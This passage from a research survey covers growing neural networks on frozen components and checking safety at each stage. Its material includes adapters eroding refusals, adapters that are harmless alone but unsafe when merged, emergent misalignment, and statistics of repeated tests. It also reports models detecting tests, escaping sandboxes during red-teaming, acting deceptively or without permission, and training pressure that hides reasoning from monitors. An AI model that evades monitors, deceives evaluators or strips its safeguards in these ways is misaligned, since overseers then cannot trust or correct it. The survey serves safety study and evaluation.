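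In the comments, Rohin Shah agrees that the research is useful but doubts that it will lead developers to find a danger and hold a system back. He compares a neural network to a laptop, which he doesn't understand mechanistically despite long training in computer science. Engineers designed laptops for people to understand and wrote good material to explain them, whereas neural networks have none of these advantages. After a team had spent years on a single image classifier, he estimated that human effort already made up more than 99% of the cost of one that people understand mechanistically.

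His main objection is that networks become harder to understand as they grow. If a network consists of neat modules, the work of understanding it increases at least in proportion to its size. He expects it to increase faster, because the modules will often be hard for people to identify. Summaries of modules also leave things out, and a dangerous detail can get lost when people summarize the summaries. A system that is better than people at its task may also use concepts that people don't have.

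Filan replies that only the developers need to understand the system, and that he is working on ways to make networks modular. He thinks the goal is hard but achievable, and that nobody really knows how hard because few people have tried. He also expects some abilities, such as planning, to follow clearer rules than image recognition does.

Since that exchange, sparse autoencoders have automated part of the search for features, which weakens Shah's estimate of the effort required. They haven't solved the problem he raised about summaries, as the large errors in the Gemma tests show. Staged growth could make modules easier to find, because the developer knows where each component begins and ends. But separate sets of weights don't necessarily perform separate functions. In the two-spirals network, each unit is a separate component, yet nobody can explain the later units without the earlier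 ones.

### A network of half a million small modules

*Neural net / decision tree hybrids* roughly estimates what it would take to understand a very large network module by module. Researchers had reportedly understood about 50,000 weights of an image network well enough to rebuild that part by hand, and the post assumes that 500,000 will soon be possible. At that size, a future model with 300 trillion weights would consist of 600 million modules, far too many to inspect. The post proposes using only 500,000 modules of 500,000 weights each, or 250 billion weights in total, which is less than a thousandth of the original size. It calls this reduction plausible but provides no experimental evidence.

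The modules would form a graph without loops, and each would handle part of the data. When a module could no longer absorb new information, the system would return it to its best earlier state and grow a new branch for the recent data. People could inspect each branch, retrain it, or cut it off. To test whether they understood a module, they could swap in a replacement built by hand and see whether performance returned to nearly the same level after more training.

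That last step weakens the test. If the rest of the network can train, it can learn to compensate for mistakes in the replacement, and the mistakes will go unnoticed. Keeping everything else frozen while testing the replacement would be stricter.

The most serious difficulty raised in the post is that having more pieces to analyse adds its own complexity. Half a million modules form about 125 billion pairs, and any pair might interact. Even if each module received signals from only ten others, there would be 5 million connections to understand. The explanations would also have to be extremely reliable. If each failed on at most one input in 50 million, all of them would be right at once on at least 99% of inputs. Somewhat lower reliability might be enough if the failures tended to occur together, but checking a few thousand examples couldn't establish anything close to the reliability needed.

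The proposed answer is to restrict what modules can pass to one another, so that they must communicate in simple concepts. This depends on what the post calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that fairly simple concepts are enough to describe and reason about the world effectively. If the hypothesis is true, narrow connections might make the whole graph readable with little loss of performance. Otherwise, the restriction would either make the network much less capable or lead it to use codes that only look simple.

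The evidence so far is thin. The post describes a plan to split GPT-2, a small language model, into a tree and then retrain it, but the code the plan builds on had handled only images and simple tables of data. In the growth experiments covered in earlier sections, language models grown on newly trained frozen blocks also did worse than models trained all at once.

### Building a model to match its explanation

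Another option is to reverse the order and build the parts to fit the explanations. Alignment researchers have suggested doing this in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network without trusting it.
2. Describe in words what each of its parts appears to do, and remove or correct any part that looks dangerous.
3. For each description, train a small model to imitate a person carrying it out. One model might learn to find wheels in a picture, and another to decide from the positions of wheels, windows and bodywork where there is a car.
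4. Connect the small models in the same way as the original parts.

The main attraction of rebuilding a model from researchers' explanations of its parts is that a mistaken explanation is more likely to show up as poor performance than as hidden behaviour, because the rebuilt model does what the researchers wrote down. An ordinary network behaves the same way whether or not researchers understand its parts correctly.

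But the developers would have to explain nearly everything the original network does, which is more than they would need to explain if they were only looking for dangers. They also have to decide how large the parts should be. Very small parts are easy to describe and imitate, but a list of millions of them might not reveal the system's goals. Descriptions of large parts are more informative, but people may not be able to carry them out. The developers could rebuild only the parts that matter most for safety, but the guarantee would then have gaps.

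Running thousands of small models would be slow, so a final step might train one ordinary network to copy the assembly. That network would not consist of explained parts. Developers could compare it with the assembly on any input, but they would again be testing only a sample of inputs.

Taking the same idea further, AI programming tools would write most of the system as ordinary code, people would review every change, and small neural networks would handle only narrow tasks, such as recognising a wheel. The strongest objection is that nobody knows how to write code that matches a large network at tasks such as holding a conversation. Supporters can point to Stockfish, a chess program that was stronger than any person before it adopted a neural network in 2020. But chess has exact rules, and programmers can test a change automatically by having the program play thousands of games, while most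 of what people want from a language model has no such test.

Readable code doesn't explain the trained parts. A reviewer can confirm from the code that the program checks for wheels before it reports a car. But a wheel detector trained only on street photographs might also respond to a round clock, and the reviewer would have to test it on new pictures to find out.

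## Do a language model's safeguards survive when new parts are added to frozen weights?

The most common way to add to a frozen network today is to attach an adapter to a finished language model. *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on running many adapters at once, reports that people had already made hundreds of thousands of them. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An adapter doesn't change any of the original weights, so one might expect the model to keep refusing them.

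*The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) argues that a frozen model "inherently" keeps its safety training when new parts are added. But its evidence is that a small model scored zero on a maths test after all its weights were retrained, which doesn't measure refusal. Experiments that did measure refusal gave less reassuring results.

### What an adapter adds to a frozen layer

A layer with a LoRA adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, turns an input x into

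h = W₀x + (α/r) BAx

Here W₀ is the frozen weight matrix. The adapter's matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B turns those numbers into a change to the output. The constant α sets the strength of that change. B starts at zero, so attaching the adapter initially leaves the output unchanged, which makes it a function-preserving insertion.

Suppose a frozen layer passes two numbers through unchanged, and α and r are both 1. A subtracts the second number from the first, and B adds twice the result to the second output. For the input (3, 1), A gives 2 and B adds 4, so the output is (3, 5) instead of (3, 1). For the input (1, 1), A gives 0, so the output stays (1, 1). A rank-one adapter therefore measures one quantity in the input and changes the output along one direction.

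Leaving out the adapter's term restores the original layer exactly. Hu and colleagues point out that if a developer has merged the adapter into the original weights W₀ so that the model runs no slower, subtracting the adapter's part recovers W₀. But rounding can leave small differences, so keeping a copy of W₀ is safer.

Adapters are much smaller than the models they modify. GPT-3's layers are 12,288 units wide, and a square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one adapter for it has 24,576. Hu and colleagues stored a rank-four adapter for GPT-3 in 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), adapters of rank 4 to 32 increased the number of weights in Gemma-2-9B by between 0.048% and 0.387%. But a low rank limits only the number of directions in which an adapter can change a layer's output, not how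 large training can make those changes.

### Refusals after harmless training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. They also made versions of each model with extra refusal training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They trained a rank-32 adapter in some runs and all the weights in others. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that each model then answered, as judged by another language model and averaged over two runs.

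| Model | Before | Adapter, 100 examples | Adapter, 5,000 examples | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| with 256 refusals | 0% | 24.5% | 58.8% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| with 10,000 refusals | 0% | 11.0% | 31.2% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| with 256 refusals | 0% | 0.1% | 21.2% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
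| with 10,000 refusals | 0% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

The models with adapters kept far more of their refusals than the fully retrained ones, but the advantage shrank with more training. Freezing may not explain the whole difference, because the adapter runs also used a different learning rate and fewer training steps.

A perfect safety score before the addition did not predict a good one afterwards. The standard Llama model initially answered 6.2% of the harmful requests, and a version trained on 256 extra refusals answered 0%. With an adapter trained on 100 examples, the standard model answered 2.4% and the version with extra refusals answered 24.5%. The loss of safeguards would also have been hard to detect with a test of general ability. With an adapter trained on 5,000 examples, the standard model answered 44.8% of the harmful requests, but its score on the multiple-choice exam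 MMLU had fallen by only 3.3 percentage points.

To find out what happens to refusal inside a model, Guo and colleagues converted the activations after each layer into scores for possible next words. They then compared the highest score for a word that begins a refusal with the highest score for a word that begins a compliant answer. In the aligned model, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score in the late layers. After they retrained the model on 100 examples, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and further. Similarly, the frozen unit h₁ in the alarm example kept its value while a new unit outweighed it. The researchers retrained all the weights in this test, so it is only indirect evidence about adapters.

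Guo and colleagues also copied the activations after the last layer of the aligned model into the retrained one, which restored 96.9% of the original lead for refusal. They conclude that the last layer causes the change. But nearly everything that determines the next word passes through that point, so the figure would be close to 100% wherever in the network the change occurred.

How easily refusals can be restored is better evidence that the refusal signal survives. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals brought the share of harmful requests the model answered back to 0%, and 50 restored refusals after training on 5,000. Making the retrained Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals begin its answer with an apology cut the share from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights.

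### Freezing the weights that matter most for refusal

If training weakens refusals, a developer could try to freeze the weights that refusals depend on and train the others. Two papers from 2024 tested this and reached different conclusions.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat. A weight's score is its value multiplied by the slope of the model's error on a set of refusals, ignoring the sign. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1, roughly how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. Weights that mattered for refusals but not much for general ability made up about 3% of the model, and removing them eliminated most of its refusals.

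Wei and colleagues then froze the weights that scored highest for refusals and trained the rest on a few harmless examples. With ten examples, freezing 67% of the weights reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, the share fell only from 94% to 89%. Freezing 48% made no difference with 50 or 100 examples. They suggest that training creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

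Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for whole layers instead. They put every question into the same template so that the last token was always identical and any difference in its activations had to come from the layers' processing. Harmful and harmless questions gave similar activations in the early layers, but the activations quickly diverged from a certain middle layer onwards. Base models without safety training showed no such separation.

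To find the exact range, the researchers multiplied the weights of different groups of layers by a constant close to 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, such as how to kill a computer process, the model refused. In Llama-2-7B-chat, scaling up layers 6 to 14 raised refusals the most, from 169 to 297. They called such layers safety layers, froze them, and trained all the others.

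| | Wei and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they froze | Individual weights scattered through the model, up to 67% of the total | A block of neighbouring layers, nine of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat |
| What they trained | All other weights | All other layers |
| Models | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-7B-chat and three others |
| Harmless training data | 10 to 100 examples | Thousands of examples |
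| Safety measure | Share of 100 harmful requests that got no recognisable refusal | Share of 520 harmful questions the model was willing to answer |
| Llama-2-7B-chat with nothing frozen | 94% (100 examples) | 10.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat with the most protective freezing | 89% (100 examples) | 2.9% |

The results are consistent, because Li and colleagues also tested scattered weights chosen by Wei and colleagues' method and found that freezing them didn't protect the model. Llama-3-8B answered 44.4% of the harmful questions with nothing frozen, 43.7% with the scattered weights frozen, and 9.6% with the safety layers frozen. Like freezing the scattered weights, freezing a block of other layers didn't protect the model.

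However, training on harmless data did far more damage in Wei and colleagues' tests than in Li and colleagues', even on the same model, so it is unclear whether freezing the safety layers would have preserved the safeguards in Wei and colleagues' tests. Freezing these layers also gave less protection when the training data included harmful examples. With the highest proportion of such examples, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 68.3% of the harmful questions with the layers frozen and 93.5% with nothing frozen.

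Freezing a block may work better partly because scattered freezing leaves some trainable weights in every layer, so every layer can learn to compute something new. A frozen block avoids this but doesn't guarantee protection, because the layers around it can still change its input or stop using its output. The number of frozen weights is also a poor guide to whether safeguards survive. Guo and colleagues' Llama model lost many of its refusals even though an adapter leaves all the original weights frozen.

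*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) lists frozen middle layers among current defences and repeats that freezing scattered weights generally doesn't stop attacks. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) argues that freezing safety-related weights limits how well a model can adapt. Li and colleagues saw little sign of this on the task they trained for, but a task that needed changes in the middle layers could be harder to learn with those layers frozen.

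### Small adapters can change behaviour broadly

A model can also become unsafe while it still refuses harmful requests. Training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as risky financial advice or code with hidden security flaws, can lead a model to give harmful answers to ordinary questions on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They usually measure it by asking the model harmless, open-ended questions and having another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

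*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained adapters of different sizes (ranks) on flawed code while keeping the underlying Qwen2.5 models frozen. In the 32-billion-weight model, broad misalignment was most common at rank 1 and fell close to zero by rank 64, even as the model wrote insecure code more often. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight models, broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. So a smaller adapter is not necessarily safer. Perhaps a rank-1 adapter is too small to learn when to write flawed code, and a general shift in behaviour is the easiest way to fit the examples.

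When an added adapter makes a model misaligned, the frozen weights can produce much of the misaligned behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Soligo and colleagues, in which a model with an adapter gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. They found a direction in the activations that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. Removing it from every layer's activations reduced the rate to 0.25%, but removing it from only the adapter's update reduced the rate to 13%. A rank-one adapter also changed the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to this one. The frozen layers above the adapter probably turn its small change to the activations into the misaligned behaviour.

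In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model by training adapters of rank 1 and rank 32 on financial advice. The low rates of misalignment after training on flawed code in a model of that size therefore seem to depend on the training data.

Much of the model's apparent quick recovery from misalignment after 40 examples of good advice disappeared once the researchers corrected for answer length, because the good answers had been much longer than the bad ones. With the lengths made similar, they could also misalign the model again, which the 40 examples had first appeared to prevent. A developer who tests a repair could be misled in the same way if the repair data differ superficially from the original data.

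Earlier work had found that the direction of a rank-one adapter's weights turned sharply when misalignment began. In Rao and colleagues' runs, such turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour, so watching the weights would not have replaced testing the model's answers. StrongReject, a standard test of how models respond to harmful requests, did not show a strong sign of the misalignment either. A stage check that tests only refusals could therefore pass a model that gives dangerous advice in response to innocent questions.

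The choice of harmless questions also affects whether a test detects misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They trained adapters on bad answers for one combination and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. After training on bad medical tutoring, for example, harm would be more likely to appear in finance tutoring than in summaries of medical texts. A test that covers many subjects but includes only summarisation could miss it.

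Inspecting a new component's training data is not enough either, because the source of the training signal also matters. In other experiments, Askin and colleagues had a misaligned model teach an aligned one using harmless prompts. The student became misaligned even when it wrote all the answers itself and the teacher only scored how likely each word was.

### Adapters that pass alone and fail together

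*Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that adapters that are harmless individually can make a model unsafe when merged, even if the request contains no special wording. The paper studies deliberate attacks, but it also cites earlier evidence that merging models can weaken safety without an attack.

As in the digit network earlier, two additions can together eliminate a margin that neither eliminates alone. Suppose a model scores refusal 1.0 higher than compliance on some harmful request, and two adapters each reduce this margin by 0.6. With either adapter alone, the margin is 0.4 and the model refuses. If the effects add up, the margin with both is −0.2 and the model complies. The combined effect can also be larger or smaller than the sum, because an adapter in an early layer changes the input to adapters in later layers.

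If a developer always stacks adapters in the same order and never removes any, each growth stage adds only one new combination to test. But when users can switch adapters on and off, ten adapters allow 1,023 combinations and twenty allow more than a million. Testing an adapter by itself therefore gives weak evidence of how it will behave when users combine it freely with others.

### How well do defences work?

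Defences can act before, during or after the new training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes several that act on adapters. One method uses the difference between an aligned model and its base model to identify directions associated with safety. If an adapter's update points too far away from these directions, it projects the update back onto them. SaLoRA is designed to preserve the model's activations on safety-related prompts, and AsFT restricts the direction of each training step.

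Other defences monitor the output. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) constrains the few tokens that matter most for safe answers more tightly than the rest, because a uniform penalty could be too weak to keep the model confident in those few. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, estimate during training how risky the model is becoming and tighten the limits on updates as the risk rises. They report that models with 3 to 8 billion weights stayed aligned and remained competitive on the new task. The defence is only as reliable as the risk estimate, which comes from another model's judgement or from activations.

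In direct comparisons, defences reduced the damage but rarely removed it. With the lowest proportion of harmful examples that Li and colleagues tried, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 26.0% of harmful questions after ordinary retraining, 20.7% with an existing defence called Lisa, and 7.9% with frozen safety layers. With the highest proportion, the figures were 93.5%, 80.3% and 68.3%. Guo and colleagues tested a training method that favours weight settings where small changes have little effect. After retraining on 100 harmless examples, the standard Llama model answered 63.3% of harmful requests with this method and 75.4% without it.

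Repairing the model afterwards seems easy, since Guo and colleagues needed few refusals to do it. The repair usually did little harm to other abilities, but one repaired model's accuracy on a reading test fell by 10.6 percentage points. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers have defeated several defences of this kind. Their own provable limits don't yet cover a language model's refusals.

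All these experiments used fairly small models, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest ones are equally fragile.

### What to recheck when no old weight has moved

Earlier test results still apply to the model when its adapters are switched off and the original weights are intact. When the adapters are on, only the layers below the first one are sure to give the same activations as before on the same text. This guarantee is of limited use because each word the model generates becomes part of its input, so once an adapter changes one word of an answer, those lower layers receive different text for the rest of it.

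The developer therefore needs to test the whole model again, in the form in which people will use it:

- Harmful requests need a new test after the last round of training, because an adapter that preserved refusals after 100 examples may not preserve them after 5,000.
- Harmless requests need one too, across different tasks as well as different subjects.
- Every combination of adapters that users can switch on needs its own test, at the strengths they will use. If that is too many, the developer can restrict which adapters may run together.
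- A merged model needs a test after merging, especially if the developer has rounded its weights to save memory.
- Explanations of frozen features need a recheck too, because a feature that used to trigger refusals may still respond to harmful requests when the model no longer refuses them.

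## How much does a long series of passed checks prove?

A sound verifier never accepts a false claim, so if it passes a network at each of twenty growth stages, the twentieth proof is as strong as the first, and no chance of error builds up. But every proof covers only the same requirement, which is how Pham and Sun's digit network could keep every certificate while it forgot six of its ten digits.

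A sampled test, the usual check for a language model, can pass a bad network by luck. The chance of this may be small at one stage, but it adds up over many stages unless the developer makes each test stricter.

### How many samples a check needs

Suppose a developer tests a network on N inputs, drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and counts the failures. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test makes the network look much better than it is. The chance that the true failure rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most

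β = exp(−2Nε²), so N = ln(1/β) / (2ε²) samples are enough.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use the same inequality to extend the guarantee for a safe box of weights from sampled inputs to a whole task. The sample sizes below are not in their paper but can be calculated from the formula.

For a margin of error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of being wrong, the number of test inputs N is ln(20)/0.0002, or about 14,980. If about 150 of those inputs fail, the measured failure rate is 1%, and the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%.

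If twenty independent stages each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of these claims is wrong can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer can allow each check a 5%/20 = 0.25% chance of error. N is then ln(400)/0.0002, or about 29,960. The 5% limit holds even if the errors at different stages are related, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

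Stricter checks are cheap here because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. Even a thousand stages would need only about 49,520 samples each. Other formulas give different answers:

| Formula | Samples at 5% error | Samples at 0.25% error |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 14,980 | 29,960 |
| Chebyshev's inequality | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Normal approximation | 6,760 | 19,700 |

The last two rows assume a variance of ¼, the largest a yes-or-no result can have. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues discuss all three, but don't count the normal approximation as a strict guarantee because it is exact only in the limit of very large samples.

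A margin of 0.01 is also coarse. If none of the 14,980 inputs fails, a more exact calculation gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about one in 5,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million inputs without a failure. Even one in a million might be too high for a failure that could kill people.

### When the errors add up

The 64% figure matters only if the developer relies on all twenty results at once. If the developer tests the whole network against the same requirement at every stage and deploys only the final version, the last check supports the claim by itself, with a 5% chance of error.

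The total does matter if people use each version while the developer builds the next, or if the final safety argument combines a result about one component from stage three with a result about another from stage seven. A developer who freezes components to avoid repeating old checks will usually depend on results from many stages.

Damage can also build up without any statistical error. Suppose each check compares the new version only with the previous one and allows the failure rate to rise by one percentage point. A network that starts with a 1% failure rate could pass twenty checks in a row and end at 21%. A fixed limit on the failure rate prevents this.

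### Fresh samples from the conditions of use

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same mixture of inputs that the network meets in use. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that this rules out choosing the inputs by a rule of thumb. A deliberate search for failures doesn't measure how often they occur, but it is still valuable. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes how the company set its strongest models to attack the isolated systems in which it trains new ones. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, which random samples of ordinary activity might never have revealed.

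The mixture of inputs can change as a network grows, because people use its new abilities for new tasks. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, and one test task in a hundred is long. Its measured failure rate will be about 0.3%. If people then use the model for long tasks half the time, it will fail about 10% of the time. Running more tests on the old mixture would only measure the 0.3% more precisely.

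OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so even inputs copied from real use could give a misleading failure rate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend tracking how often models detect that they are being tested, and blocking further progress when that rate reaches set levels.

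### Trying again until something passes

When a component fails its check, the growth loop discards it and tries another. Suppose each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Among ten unsafe candidates, tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Among a hundred, it is 99.4%. The 5% rate is illustrative and was not measured on a real test.

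In the earlier alarm example, no second stage could both compute XOR and meet the safety requirement, so a sound verifier would reject every attempt. In a larger network with the same conflict, a developer who relied on sampled tests and kept trying would probably end up with an unsafe network that passed them.

How much a pass proves also depends on what share of the candidates are safe to begin with. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are safe, and that safe candidates pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 5% of the time. Then 95 safe and 45 unsafe candidates pass, so about a third of those that pass are unsafe.

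Developers can allow for retries by making each attempt stricter than the last. If the permitted error is 2.5% on the first attempt and halves with each further attempt, the total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts they make. With Hoeffding's inequality, each halving adds about 3,470 samples, so the tenth attempt needs about 49,640. For this to work, developers have to count every failed attempt, including those left out of published reports.

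OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a retry can arise in practice. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without permission. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training runs, each of which would produce another candidate. A later pass would be weaker evidence if many candidates had already failed the same tests.

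### Reusing one test set

Twenty checks with fresh samples need about 599,000 inputs in total, so developers have a strong reason to reuse one test set. But once a developer has seen a result, the next version of the network may depend on that test set, and the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies. Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis.

An extreme example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers came from coin flips. A developer hands in a random answer sheet, learns only whether it scored above or below half, and reverses every answer if it scored below. The developer repeats this for 1,001 sheets, then takes the majority answer to each question. These answers will score about 60% on the test, but only about 50% on new questions of the same kind, because coin flips decide those answers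 too.

How much a developer can safely reuse a test set depends on how much each result reveals. Three cases for twenty stages, all with a total error of 5% and a margin of 0.01, show the difference:

- If the developer stops for good at the first failure, there is only one sequence of twenty networks to cover. One set of 29,960 inputs is enough for all of them.
- If the developer sees only "pass" or "fail" and continues either way, the answers could lead to about a million (2²⁰) different networks. Covering all of them takes about 84,300 inputs.
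- If the developer sees the exact number of failures each time, the same method of counting gives about 1.36 million inputs. Fresh samples at every stage would then be cheaper.

These calculations assume that the test set affects development only through the reported results. They no longer apply if developers read the individual failures and train the network to avoid them. That is often the right way to fix a model, and OpenAI did well to build new tests from the failures of its long-running model. But once developers have used those tests to correct the model, passing them provides little evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

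### When an interpretability measure becomes the target

A developer might also accept or reject components based on their internals, for example by passing a component only if a feature associated with deception stays weak. Any such measurement contains some error, and choosing the candidate with the best measurement tends to select for favourable errors. If ten candidates are equally dangerous and the errors are normally distributed, the measurement for the safest-looking one will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too low.

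Including the reading in the training objective applies much stronger pressure, because training then adjusts the weights to lower it. The network may lose the dangerous property, or it may keep the property in a form that the measure doesn't detect. The reading falls either way, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which happened. A second measure not used in training would help, but it also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps discarding networks until one passes it.

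Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. The Indian Express reports that, under OpenAI's September guidelines, the automated graders that score a model's work during training should not see its reasoning. Otherwise, training could reward the model for reasoning that looks good to a grader.

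OpenAI has already broken this rule by accident. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a community post about a disclosure of May 7, 2026, reports that some training runs had included the chain of thought in the reward, against OpenAI's policy. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI found no clear signs that the models had become harder to monitor, and asked three outside groups to review its analysis.

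That result is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about a measure that developers deliberately train against, because the exposure was accidental and a test could miss a small loss of openness. Also, a chain of thought is text that the model writes, whereas an interpretability measure is computed from the model's activations, so the two might respond differently to the same pressure.

OpenAI already uses activation readings as a live check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The staff responsible are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so an unresolved alert counts as a failure. Pausing a run doesn't train the model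 to evade the classifiers, but if developers kept changing the training until the alerts stopped, they would still be selecting for models that the classifiers don't flag.

The incentive to score well could soon become stronger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits for advanced models, which a company could pass only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient. The criteria for the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI says that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities increase, so companies would face the most pressure to make their models look monitorable just as monitoring them became harder.

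### Stage checks for medical devices and frontier models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and OpenAI both have rules for checking AI systems before they change, but neither set covers growing a network while keeping parts of it frozen.

The FDA lets makers of medical AI plan some updates in advance through predetermined change control plans. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the guidelines allow this only if the maker can show beforehand that the planned updates are safe, and they suggest safe boxes of weights as one way to guarantee this. Without such a guarantee, they write, an update to a safety-critical model needs a complete re-evaluation to satisfy regulators. Agreeing on the change in advance should also make it harder to choose a convenient test after seeing the results.

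OpenAI's approach requires a new argument for each training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

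The documentation must cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how monitors watch it. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review that follows. Someone outside the group that wrote the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

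Several vetoes protect against a mistake only to the extent that the reviewers make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they all rely on the same misleading document, that chance could be 20%. The dissenting report should help because it gives the reviewers a second account of the risks.

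Approval doesn't last for the whole run if something goes wrong. Bu reports that training stops automatically when nobody responds in time to a priority alert. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, the developer has to start a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers investigate the cause and the company publishes their findings.

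OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and they cover only reinforcement learning, not how people use the finished model. In November, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it also requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before the public can. Mowshowitz considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. If developers counted only successful violations, a model that kept trying could pass every check until one attempt succeeded.

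Outside assessors could provide evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's own tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes the company's agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Apollo plans to examine separately whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A failure in one area could reveal a problem missed by repeated passes in another. Goodfire, another of the four, will use interpretability to monitor training runs. Mowshowitz objects that the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

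A late failure can also cast doubt on work that has already passed. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track every use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its effects. For a network grown on frozen parts, this record would list every later component that learned to use the faulty one, and removing the fault could mean retraining them all.
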